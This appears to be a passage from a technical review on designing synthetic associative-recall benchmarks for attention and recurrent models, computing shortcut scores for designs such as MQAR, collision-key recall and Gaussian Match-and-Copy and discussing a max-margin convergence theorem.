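A relevant token can have the same average as the others and still be recognisable. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) builds each sequence's shift from several fixed directions, with new weights drawn every time. In one version, the weights are normally distributed around zero, so the shift along each direction is positive in about half the sequences, negative in the rest, and zero on average. Within each sequence, the relevant token still tends to lie further out along those directions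 than the other tokens do. Attention heads can learn to attend to such tokens without a query, for example with one head for each sign.

This cue is still a property of a single token's distribution, so it is a first-order statistic in the sense used here, even though its mean is zero. It takes longer to learn than a constant shift. Sagitova and colleagues show that the heads learn a constant shift after a number of samples proportional to the dimension $D$, while the remaining directions take on the order of $D \log D$ samples. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to learn a constant direction about ten times sooner than one whose sign flipped at random. This suggests that if a benchmark contains both a mean shift and a real correlation with the query, a model may learn the shift first, though they did not test that combination.

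Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) describe another case in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*. In one variant, the generator draws all tokens from the same distribution and then chooses the relevant one, favouring tokens with a large projection on $k^*$. In the extreme form, it always chooses the token with the largest projection. With ten tokens, the chosen token's projection then averages about 1.54 instead of 0, and a detector that has stored $k^*$ is right every time. Drawing all tokens from the same distribution therefore doesn't prevent the shortcut if the choice of the relevant token depends on their values.

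### Whether the task tests induction

Because of the mean shift, Gonon and colleagues doubt that single-location regression favours an induction circuit. They classify the task as a version of GMC with a fixed query and, in their comparison of benchmarks, mark the circuit as unlikely to emerge.

They base that judgement on the existence of an easier solution, not on inspecting models trained on the task. The nearly rank-one key-query matrix supports them, since it shows that a real attention layer learned the easier solution. But the model had only one layer and could not have implemented the two-layer circuit, so the experiment does not show what a deeper model would learn. A deeper model would be unlikely to develop the circuit, because it would not help when the query is constant and there is no successor to copy.

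The criticism is a sound warning to benchmark designers, but it does not count against the original paper, because Marion and colleagues wanted to explain how attention handles inputs in which only a few tokens matter and the model represents meaning as directions. They state that they identify the relevant token by learning $k^*$ rather than by using a reference token. The conference slides for *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) give the same aims: sparse information, a random position and linear structure.

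Their motivating example is sentiment in pairs of sentences such as "The city is dirty. My white cat is very cute." The label depends only on the sentiment adjective in the second sentence, here "cute". The question is the same for every input, so one stored direction could plausibly pick out the word that matters. They tested BERT, a pretrained language model, by fitting a linear classifier to the embedding of its extra first token. The classifier was right for 95% of new sentences with familiar adjectives, and for 64% to 75% when the adjectives, the sentence pattern or both were new. This is evidence that BERT collects the relevant information in that token, but it has no bearing on match-and-copy.

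The objection carries more weight against a later use of the task by Duranthon and colleagues, who present single-location regression as a formalisation of information retrieval and discuss associative recall as a related task. They prove that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error and that a linear substitute cannot. In the extreme variant, where the relevant token is the one with the largest projection, softmax makes no error, while the best linear version does little better on long sequences than always predicting zero. These results are good evidence that softmax is better at isolating one token once the scores are available. Associative recall also requires the model to compute those scores from a changing query, which this task leaves out. They acknowledge the missing query vectors as a limitation and explain that the task's structure makes them unnecessary.

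Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further in making attention independent of a query in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression*. Their version keeps only each token's attention score with itself, yet it still finds the relevant tokens in simulated data and picks out emotional words in real comments. The method must assume that relevant tokens share a distribution across inputs, because otherwise nothing would define them as relevant. This assumption suits sentiment analysis, where emotional words have something in common. In a recall benchmark, it is a flaw if the matches share a distribution that sets them apart from the other tokens, because a model could then find them without using the query.

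### Two checks before training

A designer can look for this flaw using only the data generator, before training the model that the benchmark is meant to test.

One check is to generate many sequences and subtract the average embedding at the unmatched positions from the average at the matched positions. Even in sound data the difference will not be exactly zero, so it should be compared with the difference expected by chance. For ten tokens of 64 dimensions with variance 1 and no shift, 1,000 sequences give a difference with a length of about 0.27. The shift in single-location regression has a length of 5.66, so it would be obvious.

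For symbols, the equivalent test is to compare how often each symbol occurs at matched and unmatched positions. In the "Induction Head" task that Fu and colleagues used, the matched position always holds #, so this comparison reveals the fixed trigger. In a recall task with letters as keys and digits as values, the designer should compare matched keys only with unmatched keys, because including the values would merely show that keys are letters.

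This check misses the cues described above that leave the mean at zero, so the designer also needs to train a classifier to predict the matched position from the context without the query. Its accuracy on new sequences should be one divided by the number of positions that could hold the match. For "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", that is 25%, because only the four letters are candidates. For the task with #, the classifier would reach 100%. With ten candidates and 10,000 test sequences, the standard error at chance is 0.3 percentage points, so an accuracy of 11% would be suspicious.

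The classifier must be flexible enough to find the cues a model could use. A linear score for each token detects a mean shift but can miss a difference in variance, which a small nonlinear network can detect. The classifier should also be able to compare tokens within the context, because the match may stand out only relative to the other tokens. For example, the matched key might be the only one that occurs twice.

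The classifier also needs enough data. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) examines how much training data attention heads need to find the relevant token when the query is fixed. Its calculations, which agree with simulations, show sharp thresholds in the number of sequences per dimension. As the data increase, heads learn the strongest directions first. With too little data and weak regularisation (the penalty on large weights), heads can also differ merely because they have fitted noise in the sample. A classifier trained on a small sample might therefore perform at chance on new sequences, while the model under test, with far more data, learns the cue. The safest choice is to give the classifier as many training sequences as the model will receive.

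A result at chance shows only that this classifier found no shortcut. For stronger assurance, the generator has to give all candidates the same distribution and choose the match independently of their values. One-layer control models can provide a further test once training starts. If the classifier scores above chance, for example by finding the match in 40% of new sequences, a model can do so at least that often without using the query, and the designer should fix the data before training on them.

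## Choosing keys, values and queries so that shortcuts score low

Symbols have no mean to shift, but the rules for choosing and placing them can also give the answer away. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found this problem with tests used on language models built on convolutions, which mix each position with those at set distances before it. These models had solved synthetic recall tests perfectly but were much worse than attention at recalling earlier phrases in ordinary text. *Zoology* attributes the mismatch to the tests, in which each sequence had one query at a fixed position and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens, less than the number of model dimensions.

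In sequences like "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the query always comes ninth and its match is 2, 4, 6 or 8 places back, so a model only has to handle four distances. The small vocabulary also makes shortcuts easier. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, the token embeddings can all be perpendicular to each other, and a memorised key set works without interference.

### How MQAR answers the complaint

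Arora and colleagues proposed MQAR as the remedy. At every position whose token has occurred before, the model must return the token that followed the earlier occurrence. After the pairs "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the queries A, C, F, E and B have the answers 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The generator makes each sequence in four steps:

1. It splits the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into 4,096 keys and 4,096 values.
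2. It gives every key a random value.
3. It selects some of these pairs and places them at the start of the sequence.
4. It places each selected key a second time, as a query, at a random distance from the first.

Short distances between a key-value pair and its query are more likely than long ones, following a power law. This pattern comes from real text, where most repeated word pairs recur within 100 tokens. Sequences have 64 to 512 tokens, and those with 256 tokens contain 8 to 64 key-value pairs.

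This addresses all three complaints, but Arora and colleagues designed MQAR to explain why architectures differ on real text, not to rule out memorised keys. Although their definition allows any token to be a key, the generator's first step permanently fixes each token's role.

### Which tokens can be keys, and how many

The key-query matrix needs no term for a token that is never a key in training. The designer should therefore use every ordinary token as a key in some training sequences, except for a group held back for testing. Changing the keys from sequence to sequence, as Bietti and colleagues did with random triggers, lengthens the list of keys that a model must store and slows training.

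The earlier idealised calculation, for 128 dimensions, extends to any number of dimensions $d$. With $n$ stored keys, an unseen key's match has $n/(n+d-1)$ of a stored key's strength:

| Stored keys | 64 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (half of a 50-token vocabulary) | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| 4,096 (MQAR) | 98% | 89% | 67% |

Researchers do run MQAR on models as wide as those in the last column. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) tests models up to 2,048 dimensions wide, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. At that width, about 18,400 keys are needed to keep an unseen key at 90% of full strength.

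Using more keys means that each one appears less often in training. With MQAR's usual amount of training data, each of 18,400 keys would appear only about 350 times, compared with about 1,560 times for each of 4,096 keys. The designer can make up for this with more training data.

### Whether keys and values share a vocabulary

In the standard recall task, as Okpekpe and Orvieto describe it, any token can be a key in one sequence and a value in the next, so a model cannot assign roles in advance. MQAR's generator draws keys from one half of the vocabulary and values from the other, so a model can learn each token's role.

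Drawing keys and values from separate halves of the vocabulary lets both parts of the induction circuit specialise. The induction head needs to match only the 4,096 keys, and the previous-token head needs to record the preceding token only at values, as in the version of the circuit that Wang and Sato describe. A recurrent model can simply store something whenever a token from the value half arrives. A perfect MQAR score is therefore no evidence that the model could recall a pair with the roles reversed.

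To close this leak, the generator can draw all the tokens for a sequence from one vocabulary and assign their roles afresh each time. The tokens within a sequence must be distinct. In "A C C 3", for example, C is both the value of A and a key, so a later query C has two possible answers. Sharing the vocabulary doubles the number of possible keys to 8,192 and halves the number of times each key appears in training, to about 780.

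Position can still reveal which tokens are keys and which are values if the pairs always start at the first token, because every odd position then holds a key. Random filler between the pairs removes this cue, as long as the filler comes from the same vocabulary and repeats none of the sequence's keys.

### Calculating shortcut scores

The number of pairs determines how well a model can do by guessing. Before training, the designer can calculate the shortcut score, the score that a specified strategy would get if it didn't use match-and-copy. Suppose a sequence has $K$ pairs, and the generator draws each value independently from $V$ equally likely tokens.

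A model that always returns the same value is right with probability $1/V$. (If some values are more common than others, the score is the share of the commonest one.) A model that returns a random value from the context is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{V}$$

The first term is the chance of picking the right pair, and the second is the chance of picking a wrong pair that has the same value.

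A model can also return the value at the position most likely to be queried. If a share $p$ of queries asks about one pair, such as the last, this strategy scores $p + (1-p)/V$. When every pair is equally likely, $p$ is $1/K$ and the strategy scores the same as returning a random value from the context. In the bottom row of the table, the chance of asking about a pair is instead inversely proportional to its distance from the query, and the pairs form one block just before the query.

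| Strategy | 4 pairs, 54 values | 32 pairs, 26 values | 32 pairs, 4,096 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same value | 1.9% | 3.8% | 0.02% |
| A random value from the context | 26.4% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| The most frequent value in the context | 27.7% | 12.0% | 3.5% |
| The last pair's value, if queries favour recent pairs | 49.0% | 27.5% | 24.7% |

The first two columns use the settings from *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a study of small recurrent models. With 4 pairs, guessing a value scores about 0.019 and the positional shortcut scores about 0.26. With 32 pairs, guessing a value scores 0.038 and returning a random value from the context scores 0.068.

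Returning the most frequent value in the sequence works better than this last strategy, which they call the strongest one that ignores which key goes with which value. When 32 pairs share 26 possible values, some values must repeat. The most frequent one appears about 3.8 times on average, so returning it is right about 12% of the time. The designer can remove this advantage by making all the values in a sequence different, which requires at least as many possible values as pairs. The correction doesn't affect their main results, since their best models scored above 95% in this setting.

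Comparing a result only with $1/V$, the accuracy of guessing from the whole vocabulary, can make guessing look like weak recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that one-layer attention models recall about one pair per sequence on average, however many pairs there are. They recognise that this is no better than random guessing, but also suggest that it points to limited memory. A simpler explanation is that the model answers each query with some value from the context. With $K$ queries, each right with probability $1/K$, it gets one right per sequence on average. This accuracy is far above $1/V$ but requires no matching.

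More pairs lower the guessing score but require more memory. A model that fails with 32 pairs may be able to match keys but unable to store all the pairs. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, most recurrent designs solved the task with 8 pairs and fell well short with 32. A designer who wants to distinguish a failure to match from a lack of memory should therefore test several numbers of pairs and report a shortcut score for each.

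### Where the queries fall

The bottom row of the table shows how much the choice of queries matters. If every pair is equally likely to be queried, going from 4 pairs to 32 cuts the positional score from about 26% to between 3% and 7%. If queries favour recent pairs, a model can still score about 25% with 32 pairs by always returning the last value, and a larger vocabulary hardly lowers that score.

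Making the distances realistic can make the test less strict. Short distances are more common in real text, which is why MQAR also uses them more often. If pairs and queries are spread through the sequence, the designer can keep distances short without favouring any pair by choosing a pair at random and then placing the query near it. MQAR puts all its pairs at the start, so it is safer to spread its distances evenly and check realism separately. Training then contains fewer short distances, which are easier to learn.

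The order of the queries can also reveal the answers. If they come in the same order as the pairs, a model can output the values from first to last and get every answer right without using the queries. Shuffling the queries prevents this.

A subtler shortcut is available when the sequence shows the correct answer after each query. If no key is queried twice and all values differ, a model can rule out the values already shown as answers. With 4 pairs and 4 queries, guessing among the rest is right with probability 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2, then 1, which averages 52%. With 32 of each, the average is 12.7%, about four times the 3.1% from guessing among all 32 values. Boesch and Wee avoid this by replacing the answers with a mask, a blank that the model has to fill in. Querying only some of the pairs also helps.

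### Decoys that reuse the same keys

Many tests put distractors between the pairs and the query to check whether a model can retain what it has read. If the distractors look different from the real pairs, the model can use the difference to decide what to store. In one of Boesch and Wee's tasks, 4 pairs come first, then a long stretch of distractors, then the query. A model can tell the real keys from the distractors by their identity, so it can again memorise the set of keys and store only what follows them.

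Their collision-key variant closes this route. The decoys are pairs that reuse the real keys with new random values, and the first value counts as correct:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 … C 7 A 5 D 4 C 8 F 6 … C

The answer is 3, although 7 and 8 also follow C. The keys no longer distinguish the real pairs, but their position does, because they always come first. A model that returns one of the first four values at random is right about a quarter of the time, which explains the positional score of 0.26.

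The variant also changes what the test measures. A plain induction head attends to all the matches, regardless of their order. Boesch and Wee use 24 decoy pairs in sequences of 64 tokens. If these pairs reuse the four keys equally often, each key occurs seven times before the query. A model that picks a match at random then scores about 16%, and one that always picks the most recent match scores about 2%. Both models match the query correctly but do worse than a model that ignores the query and guesses by position. A low score on collision keys can therefore mean that a model cannot keep track of order, so the designer also needs an ordinary recall test to tell whether the model can match.

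Training on collision keys is also unreliable, because success depends heavily on the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and data order. Boesch and Wee trained a two-layer recurrent model ten times, with the distance between pairs and query varying at random. Only one run passed 80% accuracy, compared with three in ten for a version that also reads the sequence backwards. When training began with short distances and gradually lengthened them, nine in ten runs of each version passed. One-layer models failed on every run.

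A single failed run on a strict test is therefore weak evidence against an architecture. Even in ordinary MQAR, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly at a few. A designer who makes the data stricter should plan for several seeds, a fine grid of learning rates and a gradual schedule.

### Keys made of several tokens

Another way to stop a model from relying on memorised keys is to build each key from several tokens. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) does this in fuzzy recall, one of its 16 small tests for comparing architectures. A key might be "7 3" or "5 1 4", and values can also have several tokens. With a vocabulary of 292, there are up to 24.9 million possible three-token keys. The 100,000 training sequences have 128 context tokens each, so they can hold at most 3.2 million three-token keys, even if every value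 is a single token. Most three-token keys in the test must therefore be new to the model.

The individual tokens are still familiar, though, and a model may not need the whole key. It could match only the key's last token and copy what follows, as a plain induction head would. If all 128 context tokens are random draws from the 292, other copies of that token will sometimes cause errors, but the model will still copy from the right place about 81% of the time. To make the whole key necessary, the designer should include keys that share a last token but have different values, such as "7 3" and "5 3".

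Zuhri and colleagues guard against such partial solutions by counting a sequence as correct only if the model answers all 32 queries correctly. If the queries are treated as independent, a model with 81% accuracy per query would get only about 0.1% of sequences right. But this rule also hides real ability, since a model with 95% accuracy per query would get just 19% of sequences right. Reporting per-query accuracy as well would make that ability visible.

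Multi-token keys make the task much harder. *ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models on an earlier collection of tests, where a standard transformer scored 94.1% on ordinary recall but 29.8% on fuzzy recall, which uses multi-token keys. A score this low makes it hard to tell whether a model has trouble matching, finding where a key ends, or learning from the training data at all.

*Tasklets* also tests memorisation separately from recall. The memorisation task has 10,000 three-token keys whose values never change, so a model must store the pairs in its weights. The recall tasks draw new pairs for each sequence, but they don't detect whether a model has memorised the set of keys. In the single-token recall task, each of the 292 tokens could serve as a key about 22,000 times in training, which is ample practice for memorising the set. The noisy recall task has a similar weakness,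 because its distractors come from a separate vocabulary and a model can learn to recognise and skip those tokens.

### Values from an open vocabulary

A model can also memorise values when there are few of them. Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *HOLA*, a paper on Hadamard linear attention, while building a recall test for pretrained language models. Their first version used a small, closed list of labels, and a later one used different characters for training and test data. Both allowed shortcuts. In the later version, the characters alone reveal which set a sequence belongs to, so separating the two sets is not enough by itself.

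In the final version, training and test values are built from the same characters and word pieces, which can be combined in a very large number of ways. The generator hides sentences such as "Remember: the RAMPART code is bI8_talen-49755" in chapters of books and asks for one of the codes at the end. Each code starts with either an ordinary word or colour, of which there are only a few dozen, or one of about 5.6 billion random strings, followed by a number. In a sample of 20,000 values, 99.3% were unique, and the team found no overlap between training and test values.

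Memorising answers does not help a model on this test, but guessing from the context does. Each sequence contains at most eight codes, so a model that copies one of them at random scores at least 12.5% on average. One of the paper's models scored 19.4% on contexts of 16,000 tokens, which is at most 6.9 points better than guessing. More codes per chapter would lower the guessing score.

The same paper includes a useful control, a copying task in which the text contains only one code and the model has to reproduce it. The model has nothing to match, so failure means that it cannot find or copy a long code. If it succeeds with one code but fails with eight, the difficulty is in choosing between them.

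The designs differ most in which kind of guess they leave open:

| Design | Possible keys | Pairs per sequence | Queries | Score for a random value from the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR, 256 tokens (Arora and colleagues) | 4,096 | 8 to 64 | one per pair | 12.5% to 1.6% |
| Collision keys, 64 tokens (Boesch and Wee) | 4 in each sequence | 4, plus 24 decoys | 1 | 26% if limited to the first four values |
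| Single-token recall (Zuhri and colleagues) | at most 292 | 64 | 32 | about 2% per query, almost 0 per sequence |
| Open-vocabulary codes (Ackermann and colleagues) | billions | at most 8 | 1 | at least 12.5% |

A designer can combine the strengths of these designs by drawing keys and values from one large vocabulary, using at least 32 pairs with distinct values, and querying them in random order with the answers hidden. Guessing a random value from the context then scores at most about 3%, and always guessing the value at a particular position scores no higher. Putting near-miss keys and colliding decoys in separate versions of the benchmark makes it possible to trace a failure to the feature that caused it.

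## Building a test in which only the query identifies the match

Any benchmark that uses symbols has a finite list of possible keys. Gonon and colleagues introduced Gaussian Match-and-Copy (GMC) in February 2026. It replaces symbols with vectors of random numbers, which practically never repeat.

### The construction

Each sequence has $T$ context tokens followed by a query, and every token is a vector of $d$ numbers. The generator works in four steps:

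1. It draws the context tokens $e_1, \dots, e_T$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$ in each direction. Each token then has an expected squared length of 1.
2. It chooses a hidden position $t_0$ uniformly from 1 to $T-1$. (Position $T$ is not eligible because no context token follows it.)
3. It builds the query from the token at that position plus fresh noise: $e = C e_{t_0} + S\xi$. The noise $\xi$ has the same distribution as a context token, and the matrices $C$ and $S$ stay the same for the whole dataset.
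4. It sets the target from the next token: $v = W_V e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$. Here $W_V$ is a fixed random matrix and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 0.01.

The model receives the context and the query, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and $v$. $W_V$ never changes, so the model can learn it once and store it, but it has to find the match in each new sequence.

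The matrix $C$ sets how closely the query resembles its match. Gonon and colleagues use $C = I/c^2$, with $c$ equal to 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3. At $c = 1.2$, the correlation is 1/1.44, or 0.694, in every direction.

The matrix $S$ scales the noise so that the query has the same distribution as every other token. At $c = 1.2$, the matched token contributes $0.694^2 = 0.482$ of an ordinary token's variance, so the noise must contribute the other 0.518. $S$ therefore multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{0.518} = 0.720$. If the matched token's component in some direction is 0.30 and the noise's is −0.10, the query's is $0.694 \times 0.30 - 0.720 \times 0.10 = 0.136$. For a general $C$, $S$ must satisfy $SS^\top = I - CC^\top$.

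With noise at full strength, the query would have 1.48 times the expected squared length of the other tokens. That wouldn't reveal the match, and a model can already recognise the query because it always comes last. Scaling down the noise lets a designer change the correlation without also changing the size of the query.

### What each step removes

Because the tokens are continuous, memorising a list of keys doesn't help a model recognise new ones. A model could still fill its key-query matrix with one term per training query, as it does with a memorised key set, but this would soon produce a general matching rule. One training batch contains 512 queries, and by the formula used earlier for symbols, that many terms in 16 dimensions make the match for an unseen query 97% as strong as the match for a stored one.

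Steps 1 and 2 together remove the mean shift and every other cue that could identify the match from the context alone. With eight context tokens, a detector that ignores the query finds the match one time in seven.

Drawing the position uniformly also makes every distance from 2 to $T$ places back equally likely, so favouring recent tokens gains nothing. The matched token and its successor are drawn independently, so there are no fixed pairs to learn.

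### How dimension and context length set the difficulty

The natural strategy is to score each context token $e_t$ against the query $e$ by $e_t^\top C e$ and return the token that follows the highest-scoring one. If $\rho$ is the correlation, then $C = \rho I$ and the score is $\rho$ times the dot product of the token and the query.

The query contains $\rho$ times the matched token, so its dot product with the match averages $\rho$. The score is the dot product multiplied by $\rho$, so the match's expected score is $\rho^2 = 0.48$. The query's dot product with any other token, a distractor, averages zero. It is a sum of $d$ products, each with variance $1/d^2$, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 16 dimensions that is 0.25, and multiplying by $\rho$ gives the distractors' scores a standard deviation of 0.17. The match's expected score is therefore 2.8 standard deviations above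 the distractors' average. With 1,024 dimensions the match's expected score is still 0.48, but the standard deviation of the distractors' scores falls to 0.022, so the gap grows to 22 standard deviations.

*Attention over noisy examples* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for a related memory model. In that model too, the overlaps between the keys and the query are approximately normal, and the overlaps for the correct keys are shifted upward by the same amount.

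The match's own score varies as well, with a standard deviation of 0.21 in 16 dimensions. Taking this into account, the highest score belongs to the match with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\rho R + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z\right)^{T-2}\right]$$

where $R$ is the length of a vector of $d$ standard normal numbers, $Z$ is one more such number, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This is almost the formula for finding the relevant token in single-location regression by its mean shift. With $\rho^2 = 1/2$, the match stands out by about $\sqrt{d/2}$ in both tasks. In single-location regression it stands out along a direction that a model can store, while in GMC the direction is that of the query, which is new in every sequence.

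The percentages below show how often the highest score belongs to the match at $c = 1.2$:

| Dimensions | Expected match score | Spread of distractor scores | 8 context tokens | 16 context tokens | 1,024 context tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 91% | 84% | 29% |
| 64 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing, any dimension | | | 14% | 7% | 0.1% |

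A longer context makes the task harder because the highest distractor score rises with the number of distractors. In 16 dimensions, that score averages 0.22 with eight tokens. With 1,024 tokens it averages 0.56, which is more than the expected score of the match.

Even when the match always scores highest, attention needs large weights to focus on it. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) finds that, for a fixed gap between scores, the factor multiplying the scores must grow with the logarithm of the context length. In GMC with 1,024 dimensions, giving the match 99% of the attention requires a factor of about 13 for eight tokens and 24 for 1,024 tokens.

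Gonon and colleagues tested GMC with up to 1,024 tokens and 1,024 dimensions, but mostly used 8 or 16 tokens with 16 or 32 dimensions. At typical sizes, 1,000 training steps take about a minute on one consumer graphics card.

### Low error without a hard choice

Recall benchmarks with symbols count right answers, whereas GMC measures squared error. A designer can still calculate shortcut scores. With 16 dimensions, eight context tokens and $c = 1.2$, some simple strategies have these errors:

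| Strategy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Return a random successor | 1.72 |
| Always predict zero | 1.01 |
| Return the average of the seven possible successors | 0.87 |
| Add up the successors, each weighted by its match score | 0.50 |
| Return the successor of the highest scorer | 0.19 |
| Return the true successor | 0.01 |

No strategy that ignores the query achieves an error below 0.87, so an error well under that is evidence of matching. It is weaker evidence that the model selects a single token.

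The weighted sum in the table compares every token with the query but never selects one. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that the noise in such a sum, relative to the signal, is about the number of stored pairs divided by the number of dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, the noise is therefore very small with eight tokens, and the weighted sum has an error of about 0.025. With 1,024 tokens, its error is 0.68. Extra dimensions make the match easier to find, but in a short context they also make selection unnecessary. With 64 tokens in 64 dimensions, the match is still easy to find but selection is necessary, since picking the highest-scoring token is right 99.9% of the time and the weighted sum has an error of 0.68.

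Softmax attention can learn such a blend. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) trained a softmax layer to clean up a noisy vector using 500 context tokens. Blending is the right solution when the clean vectors lie in a flat subspace. In that case, the factor that multiplies the attention scores settled at only 0.194, and the layer performed about as well as linear attention.

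Squared error is also insensitive to small amounts of misplaced attention. If a model gives the right successor 90% of the weight and spreads the rest evenly over the other six, the error rises by only about 0.012.

On a finite training set, a model may fit the targets with its attention on the wrong tokens. Suppose the successors are the single numbers 2, 3 and 4, and the right one is 3. Equal weights on 2 and 4 also give 3. Gonon and colleagues show that the training error can vanish without attention concentrating on the right token only if the target is a weighted average of the other successors. With random vectors, this has probability zero if the number of dimensions is at least $T-1$.

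Squared error can also train the model to attend to the wrong successor. If the successors are 0, 3 and 10, the correct one is 3, and the model currently outputs a weighted average of 2, then more attention to the 10 brings the output closer to 3. A loss that rewards attention to the correct position would avoid this. Gonon and colleagues chose squared error because architectures without attention have no attention weights to reward, and they wanted to compare such architectures on the same task.

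The lowest possible error can be higher than the 0.01 they assume, which is the variance of the target noise, because a distractor sometimes fits the query better than the true match does, and no model can detect when this happens. At $c = 1.2$, with 16 dimensions and eight tokens, the best possible predictor has an error between 0.02 and 0.08. At $c = 1.1$ its error is at most about 0.014, so 0.01 is a fair approximation there. Their test set of 128 sequences is also small for measuring such fine differences, because a single wrong pick adds about 0.016 to the average error. A designer can easily generate thousands of test sequences.

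### The max-margin theorem

Low error doesn't require a hard choice, but Gonon and colleagues prove that training produces one under certain conditions, in a simplified version of the task. In this version, the query is an exact copy of the matched token, and the target is an exact copy of the token after it. They fix a perfect previous-token head in the first layer and set the value matrix to the correct one. Gradient descent then trains only the key-query matrix $W$, on a fixed set of sequences.

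A margin is the match's score minus a distractor's score. Let $\hat{W}$ be the smallest matrix for which every margin in the training set is at least 1, where a matrix's size $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Among all matrices of a given size, the one in this direction has the largest worst-case margin. The theorem is that after $\tau$ training steps, as $\tau$ grows,

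$$\frac{W(\tau)}{\|W(\tau)\|} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\hat{W}}{\|\hat{W}\|}$$

while the size of $W$ grows without limit, like $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}\|\log\tau$. Larger weights mean larger margins, so attention concentrates ever more sharply on the match. It does so slowly: the weight on the wrong tokens shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps.

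The conditions fall into three groups:

- **The data.** Some matrix must give the match the highest score in every training sequence, and the tightest margin constraints must be linearly independent. No target may be a weighted average of the other successors. Within each sequence, the differences between the wrong successors and the right one must have positive dot products with one another. Random data are likely to satisfy these conditions when the tokens have many dimensions relative to the context length and the number of sequences.
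- **Success.** The training error must go to zero, and the squared sizes of the gradients must have a finite sum.
- **Stability.** Late in training, the effects peculiar to squared error must settle down, and the distractors with the tightest margins must dominate the remaining attention.

The theorem therefore describes successful training runs but does not prove that training will succeed. Gonon and colleagues checked the conditions on one run of 40,000 steps, with eight sequences of four tokens in 16 dimensions. By the end, $W$ had nearly the same direction as $\hat{W}$, and the measurements were consistent with all the conditions.

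In other configurations, the cosine similarity between the two directions generally stayed between 0.8 and 0.95 (angles of 37 to 18 degrees). Gonon and colleagues can't tell whether those runs were still converging or had settled on another direction. Settling on another direction is possible, since work on attention with other losses has found directions that are only locally optimal. Longer runs may not resolve this, because the growth term $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tau$ is 5.3 after 40,000 steps, and doubling it would take 1.6 billion steps.

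Other work gives mixed support for expecting attention to pick a single token. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that gradient descent can train a single softmax layer to return the label of the example nearest to the query, which is a similar selection. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simpler model that learns the attention scores and the values together to fit one fixed target. Under squared error, attention sharpened only partly, because the model can fit the target by adjusting the values, and the error vanishes before attention has to pick one token. In GMC the values are new in every sequence, so a model cannot fit the target this way.

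Varre and colleagues also show that a model can attend sharply even when the task doesn't require selection. They trained a classifier on sequences in which every token revealed the label. Changing one token often flipped the prediction of a one-head softmax model, which is what they expected if the model attended to very few tokens.

The theorem guarantees hard selection on the training sequences, but it does not establish how well the matrix $\hat{W}$ matches new queries. This matrix is a sum of terms that each contain a training query, so it has the same form as a stored key set. In the run with eight sequences, it can respond only to the directions that the eight queries span, and a new query in 16 dimensions has, on average, half its squared length outside them. More sequences would cover all the directions, but the proof that the tightest constraints are independent needs at least as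 many dimensions as there are sequences containing such constraints.

The theorem also covers only exact matches, whereas the benchmark's queries are noisy. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) points out that always taking the maximum is ideal without noise, but can turn small disturbances into large errors. Suppose that, at $c = 1.2$ in 16 dimensions, two tokens of equal length score 0.48 and 0.40, and the rest score far lower. The best prediction under squared error gives them about 92% and 8% of the weight. Ever-growing weights would turn this into 100% and 0%. On noisy GMC data, a model that spreads its weight slightly may therefore be closer to the best solution than one that puts it all on a single token.

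### What the design leaves out

GMC uses one correlation matrix for the whole dataset, so a model only has to learn one comparison rule. With $C = \rho I$, that rule is plain similarity. The test can't show whether a model could follow a different rule given in the context. The definition allows other matrices, but a designer should avoid any that act on only a few directions, because a model could then ignore the rest of each token.

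Each GMC sequence has one query, always in the last position. Arora and colleagues criticised this arrangement in older recall tests, although GMC at least varies the distance to the match evenly. A single query also provides only one training signal per sequence, whereas MQAR provides many. Because each query has only one match, GMC doesn't test whether a model can choose between several matches by their order, or tell apart keys that share some of their tokens. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell apart such overlapping keys. Its benchmark extends MQAR and fuzzy recall, using multi-token keys with controlled overlaps and keeping earlier answers out of the input.

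Gaussian tokens are equally likely to point in any direction, which is the most favourable case for general matching. In GMC, every token enters the model through the same linear map rather than an embedding table, so the benchmark can't reveal failures caused by crowded or untrained embeddings. Gonon and colleagues report that attention layers trained on GMC transfer to images of handwritten characters, but a benchmark with symbols still needs its own held-out keys.

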